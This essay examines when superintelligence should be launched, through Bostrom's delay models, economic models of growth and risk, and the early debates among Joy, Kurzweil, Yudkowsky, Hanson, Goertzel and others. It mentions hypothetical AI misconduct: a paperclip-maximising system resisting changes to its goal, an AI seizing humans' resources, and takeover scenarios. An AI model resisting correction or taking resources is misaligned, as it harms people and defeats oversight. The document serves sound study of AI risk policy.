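The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch is safe. Waiting another year lowers the first by a fraction *h* of itself. They should therefore wait as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than *h*. Bostrom attributes a rule of this kind to a 2021 model by Binder. If the risk itself falls at a constant rate *r*, the best moment to launch is when it has come down to

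*p* = *h* / (*h* + *r*).

Suppose the risk starts at 40% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, while the background hazard is 2.5% a year. In the first year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 60% to 64%. That is a proportional gain of 6.7%, which is more than the hazard, so waiting is worthwhile. In the seventh year, the chance rises from 78.7% to 80.9%, a gain of 2.7%. In the eighth, the gain is only 2.4%, which is less than the hazard, so the best wait is about 7 years. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 36 years, or 37 if the risk falls at a continuous rate of 10%, which reduces it by slightly less than a tenth over a full year.

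| Yearly background hazard | Best wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 14.5 years | 8.7% | 79% |
| 2.5% | 7 years | 19% | 68% |
| 5% | 2 years | 32% | 61% |

Launching at once would give a 60% chance of success in every case.

The rule works for both moral views, which differ in which hazard to use. A person with an average of 40 years left to live has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. Someone who holds the person-affecting view, and so cares only about existing people, should use that figure. Someone who holds the impersonal view should use the chance that humanity as a whole dies out, which is much lower because new people replace those who die of old age. The higher hazard is also why one percentage point of safety justifies so little delay on the person-affecting view. Raising the chance of success from 80%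 to 81% is a relative gain of 1.25%, which justifies half a year of delay at a hazard of 2.5%.

A model on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell roughly estimates the risk of extinction from causes other than AI. At a conference, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, the other 14 points come to about 0.16 points a year. The model assumes that safe AI would make those other dangers negligible, so getting it ten years sooner would avoid about 1.6 points of risk. Hurrying would be a mistake if it raised the risk from AI from 5% to more than about 6.6%. Both inputs are guesses, but they suggest that, if only extinction counts, a small increase in the risk from AI would cancel the benefit of speed.

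People who face different hazards will want to launch at different times. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war might put the yearly chance of its own destruction at 1%. Under the assumptions in the table, it would launch once the risk fell below about 9%, while humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was about 1%. Progress in safety can therefore bring a reckless launch forward. Suppose the risk is now 12%, and researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 6%. The government would launch immediately, about 18 years too early for everyone else.

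The rule treats all successes as equally good and gives no value to the years before the launch. It assumes that everyone knows how fast the risk falls, that the hazard stays constant, and that no rival launches first. It leaves out option value, because it assumes that nothing people learn while waiting will change the plan. It also considers only the near-term effects of waiting. If researchers will make no progress for three years and then halve a 40% risk, the rule favors launching at once, although waiting would raise the chance of success from 60% to about 74%.

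### How long are the best waits?

Bostrom adds the years people live before the launch, and the small risk of dying that remains after a success. The results are close to those of the simple rule. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following waits with no discounting:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
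| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits are best only when the starting risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress. A short wait is better if progress is fast, because the danger soon falls to an acceptable level, or if progress is very slow, because more people die during a long wait and the risk barely falls. Similarly, a patient might delay an operation only briefly because she expects a better one within months or because she has no hope of a better one.

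When people can wait, the risk worth accepting in the model is much lower than the 97% suggests. If the risk falls by 10% a year, launching is best only once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it started. If it falls by 50% a year, the figure is 3.4%. But if it falls by only 1% a year, people in the model should launch at a 69% risk of killing everyone, because they would otherwise die while waiting for small improvements. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to reject at least one of the model's assumptions.

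Discounting, better lives and risk aversion each change the best wait. For a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the changes are moderate:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life after success twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with risk aversion | 8.4 years | 21% |

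Discounting lengthens the wait because centuries of extra life count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost as much as before. When success would also make life much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life to begin. But once that life would be far more valuable than life today, making it a thousand times more valuable barely changes the best date, since people still want the highest chance of surviving to live it.

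Risk aversion here means that people value ten extra years more when they expect to live 30 years than when they expect to live 1,390. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He takes the strength of this preference from health economics studies of ordinary lifespans, so applying it to lives of 1,400 years is a long extrapolation.

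The background hazard can also change. If other medical advances cut it from 2.5% to 0.25%, the best wait in the simple rule's example would rise from 7 years to about 27. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would make much longer delays worthwhile, and that people could start waiting longer as soon as they foresaw the treatments. Some of his readers object that he explores this case without estimating how likely it is. The objection matters because the harm from delay consists only of the additional deaths that occur without superintelligence. If ordinary biotechnology would save many of the same people, attributing all their deaths to the delay overstates that harm.

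### A short pause near the end

Safety research may not lower the risk at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. In the first, developers do not yet have a system capable of becoming superintelligence, so researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. In the second, the system exists and developers choose how long to pause before deploying it widely. He expects rapid progress at the start of the second phase, when researchers can examine the real system, test it under restrictions and use it to help with their work. He then expects progress to slow as they run out of easy problems.

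The timing rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system becomes available, and falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months, 25% a year for the next twelve and 5% a year after that. (These rates appear in several of his scenarios, but the four months are only an illustration.) After 16 months the risk is about 10%. Until then, the chance of a safe launch grows by more than a hazard of 2.5% a year. Afterwards it grows by only about 0.6% a year, so under the rule, the pause should end then.

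In his calculations, which include discounting and risk aversion, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If people can also choose how fast to get through the first phase, it is often best to speed it up and reach the more productive research sooner.

This conclusion depends on safety research becoming much more productive at the end. In Gan's model, even that wasn't enough to favour a late pause unless early knowledge also faded. A late pause also requires developers to recognise the critical point when they reach it and to be able to stop there. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that his models alone don't support any particular policy.

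He then lets developers test the system during the pause. At first they think its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk passes one time in five.

A simpler case shows how much a test like this can reveal. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 10% or 80%, for an average of 45%. If it passes the test once, the probability that it is the safer kind rises to 82%, and the average risk falls to 23%. If it passes twice, the average risk falls to 13%, even if researchers haven't improved it in between. But the test is poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and if those were the two possibilities, one pass would raise the probability of the safer kind only from 50% to 53%.

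When developers can test the system, the best plan is to let the results determine the launch date. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, and on average they do better than with any fixed pause. This benefit disappears if they would launch on schedule whatever the results.

### Who gains from waiting?

An average hazard hides large differences between people. Suppose an old man has a 6% chance of dying each year and a young woman has a 0.2% chance, and the risk of launching starts at 40% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Under the timing rule, the best wait is about 11 months for him and 29 years for her. Her hazard will rise as she ages, so 29 years is too long, but their interests still conflict. People who are ill or whose lives are miserable also have less to lose from an early launch.

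Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay, but this depends on who counts as worst off. If people have had a full life by about 70 and gain little from living longer, the young have the strongest claim to protection, and the best delay becomes much longer. He thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He notes that in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

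The old and the young also care about one another. He suggests that the wishes of grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by those of grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. This leaves out concern for generations not yet born, which favors waiting and has no counterpart that favors hurrying.

### Delay in models of economic growth

Economists have measured the losses from delay in consumption as well as in years of life. Bostrom describes a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they grow richer.

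An example shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and can be switched off at any time without losing the gains. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year gains 10% of consumption and puts 1% of life's value at risk, so the planner should continue as long as

0.10 > 0.01 × *v*,

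which means until *v* reaches 10. Suppose it is 6 today. It rises as people grow richer, because extra consumption does less for them while life stays precious. The speed depends on η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's utility function:

| η | Value of a year of life at *c* times today's consumption | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
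| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7*c* − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4.4% |

Moving η from 1 to 2, both common choices in economics, cuts the acceptable risk from a third to less than a twentieth. When the benefit of a technology is greater wealth, people who are already comfortable should therefore accept only a small risk to get it. But extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer, and Bostrom reports that the acceptable risk in Jones's model is much higher if AI also saves lives. Bostrom's own 97% figure comes entirely from longer lives.

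In a 2020 paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner used similar reasoning to argue that faster growth can be safer. According to Bostrom, Aschenbrenner thinks we may be living in a "time of perils", when we are advanced enough to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. People spend more on safety as they get richer, so faster growth can shorten the dangerous period even if it makes each year of it riskier.

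Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years, with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. The total risk is then about 39%. If growth were twice as fast, the period would last 50 years, and the total risk would be about 33% even if the annual risk rose to 0.8%. But if faster growth more than doubled the annual risk, the total risk would rise. Faster growth also wouldn't help if the danger came from each new invention rather than from the time people spend with dangerous inventions, because people would face the same inventions in fewer years. Aschenbrenner has since developed this line of work with the economist Philip Trammell.

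These models treat safety as something people can buy, which is different from waiting. Jones has also studied how much to spend on it. Suppose people would pay $10,000 to lower their own chance of death by one in a thousand, which implies a value of $10 million per life. Lowering the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% would then be worth $100,000 to each of them, even if nobody cared about future generations. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner similarly found in 2025 that even a low probability of catastrophe can justify large investments in AI safety, and that in some cases people would do better not to develop the technology at all.

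Someone who accepts the person-affecting view can therefore want a short delay and very heavy spending on safety research, because the spending, unlike the delay, doesn't keep dying patients waiting.

### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the 2026 paper counts only people alive today, though its author did much to persuade others of the importance of future generations. The paper states this limit and leaves the impersonal view for later work, which Häggström considers an excuse. He fears that policymakers will remember the case for speed and forget the assumption behind it, and he holds researchers responsible for what they choose to publish first.

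Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, and *Astronomical Waste* had already examined the impersonal view. But the results change a great deal when people care even a little about future generations. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Existing people do best by waiting 9.4 years, which leaves a 19% risk. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait about 20 years and cut the remaining risk by two-thirds, to 6%.

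Häggström also doubts that the models capture what existing people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not answer 20% or even 1%. People also want the world to continue, their children to be safe and their way of life to survive. In his view, replying that they haven't thought the matter through would be a kind of paternalism, and an unattractive one when AI might kill everyone.

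Häggström's strongest point is about consent. A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed, while a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He points out that the 2026 paper doesn't discuss consent.

Requiring consent doesn't by itself favour delay, because the people who would die during a pause haven't agreed to that either. A majority of healthy young people could vote for a wait that an old minority would not survive. But people who die during a pause die of causes that nobody chose to impose on them. The survivors can also change their minds and launch later, whereas nobody can vote again after a disastrous launch.

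Some readers object to how the model distributes gains and losses. Bostrom notes that the model's risk term can also represent the share of the population that a launch would kill. The inequality therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Life expectancy rises in both cases, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. Most people would consider the policy monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the 3% who survive the policy could rebuild.

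He has replied that the inequality is a test of whether life expectancy rises, not of which risks are acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to go ahead is not, even if the numbers are the same. This is a fair defence of the inequality, but in making it he concedes that life expectancy alone can't justify a launch.

The inequality also assumes that everyone shares in the success and that death is the worst possible outcome. If only one person in 20 received the longer life, the threshold would fall from 97% to 63%. If instead failure left people in conditions as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would fall to about 49%. Both reductions hold even if future generations are given no weight.

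### Would extinction through AI lose the whole future?

One critic of delay disputes the impersonal argument for it. He argues that an asteroid might destroy the whole future, but an AI that replaced humanity could build its own civilisation. If its members were conscious or had preferences, a utilitarian should count their lives too. The standard case for delay would then rest on a preference for the human species rather than impartial concern for welfare.

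He accepts that a utilitarian can consistently favour delay, for example by arguing that AI systems would lack consciousness or would suffer, but he complains that advocates of delay seldom make that argument. Opponents reply that people share many values with their descendants, while an AI that had wiped out humanity would probably care about other things. He answers that nobody knows whether a civilisation built by such an AI would be better or worse than ours by impartial standards.

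Suppose we expect an AI civilisation to be worth a fraction *f* of a human one. Preventing it from replacing humanity then saves 1 − *f* of the future's value. If *f* is 0.9, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth one million years of delay instead of ten million, which makes no practical difference to the case for safety. To bring the figure down to ten years, *f* would have to be 0.999999. The critic's objection therefore works only if the two civilisations are almost exactly equal in expected value, or the AI one is better. Not knowing which is better doesn't show that they are equal, just as not knowing the chance of extinction didn't make it 50% in Alexander's reply to Cowen.

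His second argument, which concerns people alive today, is stronger. Suppose a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people would die during the pause, or 8.3% of the world's population. If faster medical progress could have saved them all, living people would be accepting an 8.3% risk of death to cut their risk of extinction by one percentage point. Even on the impersonal view, a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year would cancel almost all of the pause's benefit.

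But that result comes from the low starting risk and the slow progress. If the risk started at 20%, a ten-year pause would be a net benefit to living people as long as it brought the risk below about 13%, even counting all those deaths against it.

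## How did caution figure in the early debates on superintelligence?

Much of the present argument about superintelligence took shape between 2000 and 2014, when nobody had built anything close to it. With no system to test and no accident record to consult, the participants argued about what caution would achieve, who would go along with it and what people would lose.

### Joy and relinquishment

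Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, opened the debate with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired (2000). He feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the construction of materials and machines from individual atoms and molecules). Each might produce things that copy themselves, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident with nanotechnology could destroy life on Earth. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030.

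Joy considered defences first. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself, and he expected similar problems with shields against germs and robots. He thought the only realistic choice was to give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment.

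Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy. The precedent is encouraging, but a country with nuclear weapons gave up little by abandoning biological ones, whereas the fields Joy wanted to restrict also promised cures and better crops. Joy knew that enforcement would be harder too. Companies were doing most of the work, so inspectors would need unprecedented access to commercial laboratories and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. The biological weapons treaty of 1972 had no such inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

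The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who argued that people can't tell even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. But if people judge consequences that badly, they can't be confident that going ahead is safe either.

### Kurzweil and More answer Joy

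The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and had helped alert him to the dangers, but the two men disagreed about how much to relinquish, as Kurzweil (2000) explained in *Promise and Peril*. Kurzweil thought that giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was hopeless, because the field results from a trend towards smaller parts across all of technology, and there is no single project to stop. He also thought a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the dangerous skills.

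Kurzweil preferred what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Nanotechnologists could agree never to build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment, or make every device fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. Such rules sacrifice very little of a technology's benefit when engineers can separate the dangerous property from the useful one. He suggested no comparable rule for AI, where the separation is much harder because the general intelligence that would make a system useful would also make it dangerous.

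Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, saying that the damage they do is far less than 0.1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He admitted that viruses are rarely deadly, but thought people would respond far more intensely to something that was. That may be true, but engineers learned to defend against viruses by surviving thousands of them, and the first escape of a lethal replicator might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

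The philosopher Max More was harsher in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He accepted that relinquishment would be rational and moral if it drastically lowered the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice, but he denied both conditions. He argued that six billion people would never all agree to it, and if only the responsible ones did, the technology would be left to the hateful and the authoritarian. In the terms of the break-even rule, partial relinquishment would make *p*₁ larger than *p*₀. Billions of people would also continue to suffer from diseases that the technology might cure. More described ageing and death as an extinction that happens one person at a time, and he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager because it assumed that the remedy would work and require little sacrifice.

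Part of the disagreement was about values, so no estimate of risk could settle it. More wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival.

In 2004 a summit organised by More's institute produced an alternative to the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology. Under the principle, decision-makers should estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology and treat natural and technological risks alike. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, consider restrictions only when a harm is severe and significantly probable, and revisit their decisions when conditions change.

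Most of this is sound advice for ordinary hazards, and it makes regulators consider the benefits lost to delay. It works badly for a danger that has never occurred, because nobody can show that such a danger has a significant probability. Without evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses, so More's principle would rarely justify a restriction, while the Wingspread Statement would keep the technology off the market.

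### "With great care, as soon as possible"

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) asked whether people should delay superintelligence or speed it up. He thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that a mistake in the system's goals could be impossible to correct. For example, a machine built only to make paperclips might turn the Earth into paperclip factories and resist any attempt to change its goal.

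Bostrom concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it sooner or later, so delay would probably not avoid its risks. A successful superintelligence could also remove other dangers, such as war fought with nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the risks of both.

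He didn't say how long a delay extra care would justify. Suppose superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of extinction if people built it now, and nanotechnology would carry a 10% risk. If superintelligence comes first and succeeds, nobody faces the danger from nanotechnology, so the chance of survival is 80%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. But if researchers used the extra years to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and waiting would be slightly better. With these numbers, hurrying is right only if the extra time would leave the risk from superintelligence above about 11%.

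In the same year, Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed. The two papers are consistent, because in the first, speed is valuable mainly as a way to escape other existential risks.

### Yudkowsky's warning

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered the greatest danger of AI to be that people mistakenly believe they understand it. One source of this belief is that everyone we meet has much the same kind of mind. If a complex ability depended on ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so the ability could not work reliably unless nearly everyone shared the genes. Human minds therefore have the same basic machinery, and people easily assume that an artificial mind would have it too.

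He also thought that AI might advance slowly for decades and then very fast. He compared it with the first nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations at that rate, the number of neutrons grows about 400-fold. At 0.9994, it shrinks to about one four-hundredth. Similarly, an AI's improvements to itself might repeatedly die out until a small change in design made them self-sustaining. If AI advances this way, people can't rely on seeing trouble in time to respond.

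Yudkowsky nevertheless rejected Joy's remedy. He thought plans that need everyone's cooperation were unworkable because a few defectors can ruin them. He wanted researchers to work out how to build Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for humans and stay that way. This research costs little more than salaries. Caution required a large sacrifice only when it included the demand that nobody build advanced AI until the research had succeeded.

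### Hanson and Yudkowsky on takeoff

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online how fast AI takeoff would be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for sudden, explosive growth in an AI's abilities.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks for investment. It plans to use its tools to improve its tools, selling almost nothing until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people design better computer tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite a huge head start on the most powerful invention of the century, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s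 and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

Yudkowsky thought the crucial difference was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A computer mouse makes an engineer slightly faster, but an AI that improved its own ability to design AI would be a better designer at every step.

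They agreed on many of the conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. A lead grows when success depends on a few crucial design choices, and shrinks when rivals can copy one another or share standards. Hanson suggested that anyone afraid of a single dominant AI should promote whatever keeps rivals close to one another. But leaked designs also help careless developers catch up.

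The dispute over takeoff speed affects what early caution is worth. Suppose safety research would reduce the risk by an amount worth 20 units. Doing it now takes effort worth 10 units, because researchers have to guess what the systems will look like. Doing it during a gradual takeoff takes effort worth 4. Acting now has a net benefit of 10 units. Waiting has a net benefit of 16 if takeoff is gradual and none if it is sudden, because the research then comes too late. Waiting is better unless the chance of a sudden takeoff exceeds 37.5%.

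If the research is worth 200 units, however, acting now is worth 190 and waiting is worth at most 196, so a 4% chance of a sudden takeoff is enough to justify starting early. Someone who thinks Hanson is probably right can still support early research if it is worth that much. But this assumes that early research works as well as later research. If early research has only a 10% chance of applying to the systems people eventually build, acting now is worth 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 units, and waiting is better unless the chance of a sudden takeoff is at least about 95%.

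In a 2017 blog post, *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson argued that the prospect of a sudden takeoff was the main good reason to work on AI risk so early. Without that prospect, he thought, people would do better to save their resources until they could see concrete problems in real systems.

### How much control does caution need?

Hanson also objected to the control that caution would require. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, wanted the world to slow its progress towards more capable AI until researchers knew how to give it stable and desirable goals. In his reply, reproduced in the LessWrong post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson argued that their fear was an old one. He reasoned that values change faster when technology does, so older generations increasingly live alongside younger ones who are more powerful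 and want different things. In his view, it hardly matters whether those descendants are people or machines.

Hanson called the proposed solution "value totalitarianism" because it would sacrifice growth for complete control over our descendants' values, much as a political dictatorship sacrifices growth for power. It would also work only if every team agreed to use good values, or if the first successful team used good values and then stopped all the others. Hanson was wary of giving anyone that much power, but he conceded the idea deserved consideration.

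The person who posted the reply objected that someone could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant, but that would be no reason to treat it as one. Another reader pointed out that past generations disagreed about religion or war, not about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer hardware. These objections weaken the comparison with children, but not the point about power. If a precaution requires someone who can stop every other developer, the harm that person might do counts against the precaution.

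### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel examined the case for caution made by the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The institute had also given him the title of director of research. When he later blogged about the project, readers influenced by the institute told him that building AGI without a proof that it would be friendly amounted to killing everyone. He replied in October 2010 with an essay that is also on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute.

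Goertzel granted a great deal. He agreed that AGI carries significant risks and could in the worst case wipe out humanity, as could nanotechnology and biotechnology. What he called the Scary Idea goes much further. It holds that advancing towards AGI without a design that is provably safe is *highly likely* to end the human race against its will. He could find no clear argument for this, so he assembled one from four premises:

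| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, but great intelligence might bring empathy with it |
| Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon lose them | Doubtful, because human values have changed many times and seem fairly robust |
| Beyond some level of ability, a sudden takeoff is fairly likely and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AI has plainly matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that point will be somewhat gradual |
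| A sudden takeoff from an AI without proven safety would very probably produce one that does not respect humans' right to exist | Unknown, and dependent on features that early systems will reveal |

He accepted that the conclusion would make sense if the premises were true. Without them, he said, the institute had shown only that something scary is possible, which is very different from showing that it is likely.

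That is a fair answer to the Scary Idea, but it is a weak argument against caution. If a sudden takeoff has a 30% chance of happening and a 50% chance of causing extinction if it does, the probability of extinction by this route is 15%. Expensive precautions could still be worthwhile at that level of risk, even though the Scary Idea would be false. Goertzel said he could not estimate either probability with confidence, so he had no basis for assuming that their product was small.

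Goertzel's essay is more persuasive about the difficulty of proving that an AI is safe. Any proof would rest on current physics, which scientists may revise, and nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any intelligent system that runs on a realistic amount of computing power will be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. If he is right, a developer could never supply the proof, and requiring one would amount to a permanent ban.

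Goertzel wanted researchers to build early AI systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study how they think and behave, and develop a theory of AGI ethics from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technologies. His plan postpones the decision about caution until people know more, which gives it option value as long as the early systems are safe.

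The plan's last step has another problem, because Goertzel also wrote that the human race is not going to halt technological progress voluntarily. If he is right, a pause may not be possible when the evidence comes in, and learning that AGI is dangerous would do little good. He can count the chance to stop later as a reason to go ahead now only if he expects people to be able to stop.

His final objection was that delaying AGI would also cause deaths, since many people die every day and he expected AGI to help cure diseases and extend life. Because his critics had compared him to the perpetrators of the Holocaust, he answered that avoiding beneficial AGI over speculative concerns would be killing his grandmother. Like Bostrom in 2003, he suspected that humanity's best hope of surviving the century was to have advanced AI help with other dangers. But these deaths count against a precaution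 only to the extent that it delays the cure, and only if the AI that supplies the cure is safe, so they are a much stronger objection to a ban than to six months of testing.

### The replies

Readers of the LessWrong post on Goertzel's essay also argued about whether intelligence brings kindness. One argued that a very intelligent AI would gain more from endless cooperation with humans than from destroying them. Others pointed out a gap in the economic version of this argument. In the theory of trade, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker partner, but the theory compares trading with leaving the partner alone, not with taking the partner's resources. If the resources that keep one person alive would yield the AI 1 unit through trade and 1,000 units when used for its own machines, the AI would do better to take them.

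Another reader found the Scary Idea believable because of what organisations already do. In this reader's view, companies chase money without creating anything of value, and political parties care more about show than about issues. The reader asked how people who can't control these organisations would control something more intelligent than themselves. Someone replied that people are nevertheless better off than they were a hundred years ago.

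Another exchange concerned what caution commits a person to. Goertzel had named Bostrom among the informed thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. When someone asked for evidence of Bostrom's position, another person cited the warnings about unfriendly AI in his 2003 paper. A third commenter pointed out that Goertzel urged caution too. The question was whether Bostrom believed that projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race unless a theory of Friendly AI came first. Nothing in the 2003 paper implies that he did, and its advice to build superintelligence as soon as possible is hard to reconcile with waiting indefinitely for a proof.

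*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) continued the argument. Muehlhauser began by noting that they seemed to agree that AGI was likely this century, that it was a potential existential risk, that a good outcome would require careful effort, and that humanity was unlikely to stop developing it voluntarily. Yet Goertzel was building AGI, and Muehlhauser thought this was reckless.

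In a dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said he felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, somehow out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser replied that it is stupid only by human standards, and that a system could pursue it with great intelligence. If intelligence tends to bring sensible goals, some of the danger disappears as AI improves, but if Muehlhauser is right, better AI only makes a bad goal more dangerous.

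### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. He thought its approach could itself be dangerous, because if developers switched on an immensely powerful system with a goal they believed to be friendly, a single error in their theory might be fatal. He trusted experiments more than an untested theory.

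He also thought the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent acts on its own conclusions. If developers could build very intelligent tools, people might get most of the benefits of AI and still check each step, so this precaution would sacrifice far less than relinquishment. But people may not be able to judge a plan of a million steps as easily as a driver judges a route. Checking is also slow, so companies have a reason to let the system act for itself.

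Karnofsky's last main point was that the institute's scenario depended on many specific claims. If five claims are each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. That makes the scenario less likely, but there may be other routes to catastrophe. By 2016 he had changed his mind and considered AI risk a priority for philanthropy.

### Differential technological development

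In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom shifted the question from how fast technology should advance to which technologies should come first. In 2002, he had proposed the principle of differential technological development, which advises slowing technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that reduce it. A government might follow it by funding research on controlling AI while leaving medicine and solar power alone. The principle requires people to give up less than Joy's relinquishment does, because it slows technology only where speed is dangerous.

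According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's 2015 summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged faster computer hardware probably bad from an impersonal point of view. He thought it would bring AI sooner, let developers succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they were building, and help small projects, which are less likely to care about safety. It would also make takeoff faster, leaving less time to respond. From a person-affecting point of view, he favoured speed.

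Bostrom's emphasis had changed since 2003. He now distinguished state risks, such as the threat of nuclear war, which last as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, from step risks, such as the arrival of superintelligence, which come with a particular transition. Hurrying toward superintelligence shortens people's exposure to state risks, while preparing for it reduces the step risk. He judged the state risks of a world without AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI, so he thought preparation mattered more.

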